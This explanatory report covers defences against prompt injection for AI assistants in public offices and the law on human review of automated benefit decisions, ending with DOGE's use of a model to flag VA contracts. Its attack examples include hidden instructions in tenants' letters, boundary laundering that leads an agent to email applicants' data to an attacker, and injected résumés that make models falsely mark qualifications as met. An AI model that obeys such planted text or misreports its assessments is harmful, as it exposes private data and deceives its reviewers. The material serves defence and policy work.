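The design also produces warnings of possible attacks. David C advises offices to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. If the quarantined model returns a sentence about bank accounts when the plan requires a number, the interpreter can reject the answer and alert someone to check the letter.

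### What still gets through

The man could instead have written that the tenant now works 4 hours a week. The quarantined model might return 4, and the interpreter would use it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses designs like this mathematically, describes the same limit. Hostile text cannot add a call to a fixed plan, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

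The tenant could also lie without using hidden text, by writing that she works 16 hours when she still works 30. A human clerk would have the same problem, and the office would need to see a payslip rather than improve its security design. The tags help a little, since a policy can require evidence for any figure that comes only from a letter.

A hidden line could also make the draft reply tell the tenant to ring a certain number and "confirm" her bank details. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give a similar example, in which an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can't change who gets the email, but it can change everything the email says. The caseworker therefore has to read the draft before sending it.

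Genuine requests to change a bank account are harder to handle, since tenants do switch banks and write to the office about it. If the caseworker tells the assistant to do whatever the letter asks, the plan needs a branch for each kind of request, including new bank details, and the letter determines which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL's fixed plan allows it. A policy has to provide the protection, for example by requiring a caseworker to ring the tenant on the number already on file before any account number from a letter takes effect.

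The caseworker can also undo the separation by accident. If she copies the letter's text into her request, the hidden line may come with it and reach the privileged model as a trusted instruction.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's tags can miss a leak. In its example, a program marks a customer as "rich", changes the mark to "not rich" if the customer's secret balance is low, and then sends an email if the mark still says "rich". CaMeL tags a value as secret when a secret condition leads the program to change it. If the balance is high, the program never changes the mark, so the mark keeps its public tag and the email goes out, revealing that the balance isn't low. Outsiders don't write the plans in CaMeL, so this kind of leak occurs only if a plan happens to be structured this way. The paper also finds that retrying failed plans, as CaMeL does, can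 leak information, because each retry can reveal one more yes-or-no fact about secret data.

### Security against completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary office tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated workplaces with email, banking, chat and travel bookings. Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise the original evaluation of CaMeL as showing a clear improvement in security. CaMeL did much better than marking untrusted text, restricting the available tools or repeating the user's instructions after the untrusted text, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

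A later test confirmed that CaMeL is secure, but not that its loss of usefulness is modest. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL against 629 attacks, and none succeeded. But with no attack under way, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let somewhat more attacks through. The 30% figure probably understates CaMeL's usefulness, because the researchers had to adapt it to their test and were promoting a competing system.

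Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, which included a second benchmark on managing industrial equipment, came from having to write the plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that reads about a change of address can decide to look up the new address, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if the plan already included that step. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so every tool needs thorough documentation. On the industrial benchmark, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models seem to write better plans, so this loss may continue to shrink.

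Those figures come from tests without any policies. The fixed plan alone protected the agents against new actions, but it could not stop private data from going into an email that the plan was already going to send. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the plan sends it. The office would need policies to prevent this. When Garby and colleagues switched on CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo's banking tasks, the number of completed tasks fell by half. Those figures therefore don't apply to the version of CaMeL that protects against data theft, and suppliers should state which version they tested.

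CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. At that ratio, the 32,000 input tokens in the first section's example would become about 90,000. When the agent operates a computer by clicking through screens, most of the cost comes from planning, because the planner has to foresee every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 such tasks cost $5.40 in total with five attempts at each, and an additional check on the contents of web pages raised the total to $11.57.

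None of this need be a serious obstacle for the housing office. Letters about reduced hours all need roughly the same steps, so a programmer can write one plan, test it and reuse it, and the office doesn't need a model to write plans. If a letter also mentions a new address, the assistant can flag it and the caseworker can start the procedure for address changes. Most of CaMeL's losses come from using it as a general assistant, which a benefit office rarely needs.

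### Follow-ups from 2026

CaMeL checks each call only when it happens, so a plan might spend ten minutes reading documents before reaching a call that a policy was always going to deny. Some rules also concern the whole plan, such as "every case that the assistant opens must end in a decision or go to a supervisor". CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the plan into a map of all the paths it could take and checks the rules against that map before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries again. The check treats loops cautiously, so it can reject safe plans.

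Garby and colleagues went further and designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label through every step. They gave a computer-checked proof that the labels control the flow of information as intended. With its checks always on, an agent built in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies. The attacker still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

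The most relevant result for public bodies concerns systems of several agents, such as a council might use, with one agent reading letters and another sending messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats requests from the coordinator as trusted. The planted instruction was now part of a trusted request, so the messaging agent's planner added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

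Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that it is possible in practically any system of this type with more than one agent and one untrusted source. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels for instructions and data when one agent calls another. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, making 949 attacks on each combination of model and defence:

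| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may well have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. Its low attack success rate without any defence therefore probably doesn't mean it is hard to fool.

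A council that buys agents from different suppliers should therefore ask how the agents pass text to each other, because the combination may be unprotected even if each supplier truthfully describes its own product as protected.

### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They differ in how much freedom they leave the model.

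| Pattern | How it works | Possible use in the housing office | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Directing tenants to the right form | Trigger the wrong item on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Fetching a file and drafting a letter | Change the content of the letter |
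| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Finding which of 300 letters report a change in income | Get its own letter misfiled |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles the other model's answers without seeing them | Copying a phone number from a letter into a form | Supply a false number |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Varied requests from caseworkers | Supply false values |
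| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | A public chatbot that looks up benefit rates | Affect the search but not the wording of the answer |

The map-reduce pattern is probably the best trade-off for a public office. If one model read all 300 letters together, a single hostile letter could affect how it sorted the other 299. With a separate model for each letter, an attacker can only affect how their own letter is sorted, which they could have done anyway by writing something untrue. The software has to combine the answers without giving the letters' text to another model that has tools.

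David C recommends an even simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An outsider isn't allowed to open an office's case files, so a model reading an outsider's email shouldn't be able to open them either.

In the housing office, a tenant may report new hours but may not edit the record, so the assistant can only file a report while it is reading her letter. The office also has to decide who wrote the text. A letter with the tenant's name on it might come from her, from the man who typed it or from a fraudster, so it is safest to treat the author as an anonymous member of the public. If the assistant reads several documents together, it should have only the privileges of the least trusted author.

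Staff can understand this rule without knowing about interpreters or tags, and a tester can check it by giving the assistant a letter and seeing which functions still work. The drawback is that the assistant can't draft a reply that draws on both the letter and a confidential note in the file, because the tenant isn't allowed to read the note. CaMeL in effect applies a similar rule to each value instead of to the whole model, so it can use the note for one step and keep it out of another. The simpler rule is the better choice for an office that doesn't need this.

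### Marking, filtering and the hiring experiment

Restricting the model's actions does not protect its answers, such as the 4 hours or the doctored reply. For those, the office has to rely on methods that make the model less likely to follow hostile text.

One method is to mark the text. Spotlighting, for example, replaces every space in a letter with a symbol such as "^", so that the whole letter looks different from the office's instructions. Another method is to use a filter that inspects incoming text and blocks or cleans it. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases like "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways, and is suspicious of any product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection.

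Filters based on language models are more flexible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that one such filter, which cleans text before the agent reads it, was at least about as secure as CaMeL on AgentDojo and used far fewer input tokens. But the paper's title raises the possibility that the field needs stronger benchmarks, and an attacker can fool the filter too, because it is also a language model. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detection product called Prompt Shields and with FIDES, which tracks the flow of information in a similar way to CaMeL. The ReLeak emails nevertheless got past Copilot's filter.

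In an experiment from November 2026, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) measured what marking adds to restrictions on roles. The experiment tried two kinds of attack on four freely available models as they screened invented résumés for 14 jobs, including software engineer, surgeon and head teacher.

In one test, an ordinary recruiter asked the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate, which only an administrator may do. When the model had just the hiring rule, it complied about 65% of the time. When the software also identified the requester and listed what each role was allowed to do, compliance fell to 6%. Marking the recruiter's text as well reduced it to about 1%. With both measures in place, three of the four models still granted every request from a real administrator, so the drop did not come from refusing everyone.

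In the other attack, the candidate hid the instruction in the résumé. Some of these texts claimed that a manager had already chosen the candidate. Others were subtler and asked the model to accept related experience in place of a required qualification. Roy and colleagues report a reduction from about 96% to below 6% when the software separated the résumé from the instructions, but the effect varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B resisted every attack after a simple warning that the résumé was not a source of instructions, while Nemotron-3-Ultra still complied when the software added the warning and marked the text. An office would have to test the exact model it plans to use, and test again when the supplier replaces it.

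The role restrictions in this experiment existed only in the prompt, so they held only when the model followed them. For the recruiter's request, an office can do better than 1%, because ordinary software can reject a waiver from anyone who isn't an administrator before the model receives it. Software can't do the same for the résumé, because the office wants the model's judgement of it. Marking is therefore most useful for judgements, and a public body should concentrate on software permissions wherever the result is an action.

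Roy and colleagues also checked the models' stated reasons. The assessment contained a new fault in all 93 cases where an attack reversed the decision, but in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. In one example, the model changed a candidate's qualifications from "not met" to "met" and gave a matching explanation. A reviewer who compared that decision with the stated reasons would have found nothing wrong without opening the résumé to see that the qualifications were missing.

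## When a person must decide: Canada's directive and the rules in the EU, UK and US

The designs in the last section limit what a model can do after a prompt injection, but they don't settle who should decide whether a tenant gets her benefit. Governments faced that question before they had language models, and Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can go wrong when software makes decisions about benefits.

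### Robodebt

The Australian government started Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with income records from the tax office. If the two didn't match, the software could divide the year's income evenly among 26 fortnights and treat the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

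Suppose a student earned nothing for 13 fortnights while she was on benefits, then worked for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. The software spread her A$26,000 evenly over the year, counted A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 for which she had truthfully reported nothing, and calculated a debt. An expert who wrote a report on the scheme called the method completely flawed in an article on Austaxpolicy, because many people on benefits work irregular hours and a student's year doesn't match the tax year.

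Officers used to investigate mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payslips. Robodebt passed this work to the recipients, who had to explain differences from years earlier. If they didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the software used the average. For much of the scheme, no officer had to check a debt before the department demanded the money.

The Robodebt scheme ran until November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a finding Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Holmes also found that removing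 people from the process was a key factor in the harm. One of the report's 57 recommendations was for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

Adding a person to the process would not have been enough, because an officer told to accept the average would have sent out the same debts. The useful safeguard was the older duty to find out what the student had earned in each fortnight.

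### Which systems Canada's directive covers

Canada has some of the most detailed rules on when a person must decide. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to new systems since April 2020. The government amended it on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing and make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, as The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* reports.

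The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions. A system has to comply if it meets all of them:

1. A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count, but the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the national child benefit, is exempt under its own statute.
2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly changed it since.
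3. It makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.
4. It replaces or assists human judgement.
5. It is in production. A small pilot counts if its results affect real clients.

The fourth condition excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. This exclusion is sensible, but a department could have mistakenly applied it to Robodebt because dividing by 26 is simple arithmetic. Robodebt also relied on a judgement that the average was good evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, and no law required that assumption. A department that relies on this exclusion should therefore be able to point to the law that prescribes its formula.

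The directive is an internal government rule enforced by the Treasury Board, not a statute that gives claimants a right to a human decision-maker.

### Scoring a housing-benefit decision

Before a system goes live, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk points form the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers anything above that.

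Suppose a federal department ran the housing-benefit assistant, which reads a tenant's letter and recommends a change to her benefit. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the tool's questions and names housing benefits as an example of social assistance. It doesn't give the points for each answer, so the scores below are invented, but the maximums are real.

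| Area | Maximum | Assistant | Answers that add points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | Many clients are disadvantaged, and fraudsters have a reason to attack the system |
| System | 17 | 8 | An outside company built the model |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 | Its results are hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | The decision concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 32 | A wrong refusal can put a tenant in arrears for months |
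| Data | 55 | 32 | The system reads personal data in free-text letters |
| Total | 169 | 96 | |

A raw score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the assistant at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. But if the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score drops to 81.6, or 48%. The assistant is then at Level II and may decide by itself.

The same thing happens to any raw score from 86 to 99. Institutions earn mitigation points for real precautions, such as consulting clients, testing data and keeping an audit trail, so some reduction is fair. These precautions may make a wrong refusal less likely, but they don't make it less serious for the tenant. It would be better if they reduced the paperwork but not the duty to have a person decide.

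Departments also score themselves, and they are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that hasn't investigated a risk can therefore score lower than one that has investigated it and found a problem.

One example shows how generous self-assessment can be. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) planned an AI assistant for staff working through a backlog of pay cases more than a year old. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, which used an older version of the questionnaire, gave a raw score of 54, which the mitigation deduction reduced to 46, resulting in Level II. PSPC rated the decisions' effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact" and justified this by discussing cost savings. For health and well-being, it discussed whether the assistant would make the pay staff's jobs less dull. Neither answer covers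 the effect on an employee whose pay is wrong. The assessment is public, so anyone can read these answers and object.

### What each level requires

The table follows the Government of Canada's draft of the 2025 amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the adopted wording may differ in places.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
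| Explanation | General description of the system, published online | Also individual reasons for any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person | A person |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

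At every level, the department has to tell clients in plain language that an automated system will make or assist the decision. At the higher levels, the notice must also direct clients to the published description. When the department gives a client reasons for a decision, it has to include the main factors behind the result and explain how officers used the system's output.

The 2023 version already required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The draft added that the person must review the system's recommendation for accuracy and appropriateness. It also told departments to record every case in which an officer overrides the system. These records are a useful check on the review, because if an officer has approved 3,000 recommendations without changing one, either the system is excellent or the officer is not really reviewing its recommendations.

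At Levels I and II, people check the system's quality and can override it, but they don't have to see each case. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* places a tool that helps recalculate employment insurance at Level I. Staff check a random sample of the claims for which no change in benefits is expected, and an officer does the recalculation if a client asks about their file. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong "no change" could deprive someone of an increase. Unless the claim is in the sample, an officer will look at it only if that person suspects a mistake and asks.

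### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for some contracts, and for decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. A benefit office would normally need the last exception. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) traces the idea to the data protection directive that preceded the GDPR.

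A decision still counts as based "solely" on automated processing under Article 22 if a person only clicks "approve". In guidelines quoted in the Dutch authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), EU data protection regulators state that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight has to be more than a token gesture. They also expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

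The Dutch consultation acknowledged that nobody had fully defined meaningful intervention. The authority published guidance that July, which Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises. Under it, assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. A caseworker whose screen shows only the model's recommendation and the figures behind it would fail this test, however carefully she read them.

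An office might also argue that its software only produces a score and that somebody else makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold banks scores estimating how likely people were to repay their debts. An applicant whom a bank had refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

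The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes the test as whether the score is decisive in the recipient's decision. The court worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank would have to explain a decision without knowing how it worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain it.

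In a February 2025 ruling on another credit assessment, the court added that the explanation must let people understand and challenge the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit* (2025).

Suppose a company sends a council a fraud score for each housing-benefit claim, and staff stop payment whenever the score is above 80. Under the court's reasoning in SCHUFA, the company's score is probably the decision, even though a council officer signs each letter. But SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations. If the council ran the scoring software itself, a court could ask directly whether the officer's part was meaningful, without first deciding whether the score counted as the decision.

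### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than the decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

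Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to make each decision. A system could comply while deciding thousands of claims under general supervision, but the office would still have to show that Article 22 of the GDPR allowed those decisions.

These duties were due to apply to benefit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the agreed date is 2 August 2028. The GDPR's rules apply in the meantime, so the delay does not permit a benefit office to automate decisions.

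### The UK and the US

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A stricter rule still covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision about a tenant's change in working hours might therefore fall under the looser rule, while a claim that depends on a doctor's letter would fall under the stricter one.

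The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that a person's part in the decision has to be active and not just a token gesture. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) accompanied a draft of updated guidance that explains the new definition. The test of human involvement is therefore close to the EU's. The bigger change is that many decisions that fail the test are now lawful in the UK as long as a person becomes available afterwards.

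The US has no general federal equivalent. Federal agencies work under M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Such decisions can include those about access to government benefits. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact systems or stop using the systems. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, trained operators, suitable human oversight, and timely human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice with written reasons. A second memorandum, issued in December 2025, added rules on buying language models but did not replace the earlier requirements.

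"A principal basis" covers more than "solely", because a system can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision. But the memorandum doesn't specify how much an official must read before deciding. It also doesn't bind states or cities, which run many of the benefit offices Americans use, and its protections apply mainly where the agency itself recognises a use as high-impact.

### Summaries, rankings and drafts

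Most public bodies want a language model to summarise a file, put cases in order or draft a letter, while a person makes the decision. Canada's directive usually covers such tools, although suppliers often say that they fall outside the rules because a person still decides. The scope guide explicitly includes a summary that an officer uses to determine eligibility, a recommendation, a score, and triage by criteria that a machine has worked out. It excludes a chatbot that directs people to government websites, or a check that all the boxes on a form are filled in.

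Ranking applicants can change results even if officers decide every case. *When is a decision automated* describes a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 until 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers gave applicants more or less scrutiny depending on their level. The Home Office defended the tool as a way to allocate work, then withdrew it when campaigners went to court.

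The defence is incomplete because the amount of scrutiny can affect the decision. If officers spend 30 minutes on one application and 5 on another, they will find more reasons to refuse the first, even if the two are equally good. The EU's AI Act takes account of this. It exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, which includes sorting applicants by personal risk.

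Summaries are harder to classify, because whether a person made the decision depends on how staff use the summary. Suppose page 41 of a tenant's 60-page file explains that her disabled son can't share a bedroom. If the summary leaves this out, a caseworker who reads nothing else will refuse the extra room. The omission then decides the case, even though the model made no recommendation. A European court could find that the caseworker's involvement wasn't meaningful, because she never considered all the relevant data. If she had read the file and used the summary only to find her way around it, the decision would clearly be hers.

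When a model drafts a decision letter, it matters whether the official has already decided. If a caseworker decides to refuse a claim, writes down why, and asks the model to turn her notes into a polite letter, the model affects only the wording. If the model instead reads the file and produces a finished refusal for her to sign, it has in effect made a recommendation, with reasons she might not have thought of herself.

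A practical test for all three is whether a different output could have changed the officer's decision. If it could, the office should treat the tool as part of the decision, record the output and tell the claimant about it. This test is probably stricter than EU or UK law requires, but it's easier to apply than judging how strongly the officer relied on a score.

Veterans Affairs Canada published an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) for a tool that summarises disability claims, although the tool makes no decisions. The assessment describes summaries with links to the original documents. Decision letters mention the use of AI, and veterans can request the summary.

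### Delay and appeal

The main argument against approval gates is that they delay decisions, and delays also harm people. PSPC's pay staff had cases more than a year old, and new ones were arriving faster than they could close them. PSPC reported that its assistant cut the time staff spent on one type of case by 22% on average. Suppose the housing office receives 2,000 changes of circumstances a month and a proper review takes 10 minutes. The reviews would take 333 hours a month, which is more than two full-time caseworkers can do, and a tenant waiting for an increase may fall behind on her rent. On this view, the office should let the system decide immediately and let people appeal its mistakes.

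But an appeal comes after the money has stopped. If a tenant loses £400 a month in benefit and wins her appeal after six months, she has built up £2,400 of arrears and may have lost her home. To appeal, she also has to realise that the decision is wrong, find the evidence and meet the deadline, which is hardest for the people who depend most on the benefit.

Appeals don't reliably correct the system either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that Australian tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases, yet Robodebt continued until 2019. Those first-tier decisions were not public and set no precedent, so the department could accept a loss in one case and keep using the same method against everyone who hadn't appealed.

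The reply is convincing for refusals, cuts and debts, but much less so for decisions in the claimant's favour. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool* describes a process in which an officer can approve a claim without a full manual review of the documents if the summary is enough to support approval. Otherwise, the officer has to review the entire file before finalising the decision. Most of the delay therefore falls on the cases where a mistake would hurt the veteran. Partial awards are the weak point, because an officer could approve a claim from the summary and miss evidence for a larger payment. Veterans Affairs doesn't say whether a partial award counts as favourable.

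This also fits advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) recommends formal, fail-safe oversight for high-risk decisions and allows lighter checks elsewhere. If 400 of the housing office's 2,000 monthly changes would reduce or stop a payment, fully reviewing only those, at ten minutes each, takes 67 hours instead of 333. That saving is worthwhile only if caseworkers use the ten minutes to find errors. A later section examines whether they do, using experiments with officials.

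The office would still need to check a random sample of the other 1,600. Article 22 covers approvals as well as refusals, so an EU office would also need a law allowing it to approve claims automatically. And an approval can hurt the tenant later. If the system overpays her by £50 a month and nobody notices for two years, she could owe £1,200 that she has already spent on rent.

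## Approval in practice: the US contract and grant cancellations of 2025

In spring 2025, US officials working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then led, used language models to help choose which public funding to end. They looked for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces, and for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship and public education.

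Both reviews included human approval, at least formally. The VA says its employees reviewed each cancellation several times, and the NEH's termination letters carried its acting chairman's signature. Reporters obtained the code used in the VA review, and records of the NEH review came out in a lawsuit, so outsiders can check much of what the approval involved.

### The first 10,000 characters of a contract

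In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has 76,000 contracts, so it would have had to review about 2,500 a day. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined DOGE's work there on 17 March. He finished the first version of a tool to review the contracts the next day, using AI to help write the code, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, which obtained the tool and the list of contracts it flagged.

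The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice. On the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. On the second, it labelled the contract "munchable" (Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel) or not, and gave a reason. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. The cut-off puzzled the experts ProPublica consulted, because OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

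The most obvious errors came in the first pass, when the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes it had received an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it had picked an unrelated number from the page. This step didn't need a language model, because public databases such as USASpending already hold the correct figures. Lavingia says VA staff later corrected the errors.

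For the second pass, Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag services that VA staff could easily take over. He left several key terms vague or undefined and included nothing about which contracts federal law requires. The model flagged internet connections for VA offices because they were "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. It also flagged a core part of the VA's purchasing system and many audit and compliance contracts. It flagged more than 500 contracts because the work looked easy to do in-house, although a hiring freeze kept the VA from hiring staff to do it.

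One contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The model returned "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract, probably because the useful text came after the cut-off. It still labelled the contract "munchable", citing a lack of evidence of essential medical work, although the contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. The tool should have stopped and passed the contract to a person when every detail came back "not found".

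Lavingia revised the prompt as he went, and ProPublica found that all the clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one set of clarifications had probably followed a complaint from a DOGE colleague that the tool was not aggressive enough. If nobody also corrects for contracts flagged by mistake, each revision is likely to make the list of flagged contracts longer without making it more accurate.

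### Who decided on the contracts

The final list had more than 2,000 "munchable" contracts. Lavingia says he handed it to VA employees, that other people chose what to cancel, and that no contract was cancelled without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, described multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff.

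Many VA employees, however, said the process was so opaque that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had picked contracts to cancel, and one employee had only a few hours to defend a service. An internal email from that period limited the defence to one sentence of at most 255 characters, or roughly 40 words, which is hardly enough to explain why a cancer research project depends on a particular machine. These earlier cases don't prove that the VA handled the AI-generated list in the same way.

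The totals give the VA's version some support. By early June 2025 the VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the list of contracts the model flagged. Even if all 600 had been on that list, they would have made up less than 30% of it, so most of the flags had been either rejected or not yet acted on.

The matched cancellations included maintenance of a gene sequencer used in developing cancer treatments, blood analysis for a VA research project, and tools for measuring and improving nursing care. ProPublica reported that the VA had not given Congress the details of what it had cancelled, and that senators were questioning both the cancellations and the use of AI. A reviewer may have understood what these contracts were for and judged them unnecessary, but without a recorded reason for each case, an outsider cannot tell whether that happened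 or the reviewer signed in a hurry.

### One question about 1,400 grants

The NEH cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. Two DOGE members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, directed the process. They looked mainly for projects that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding.

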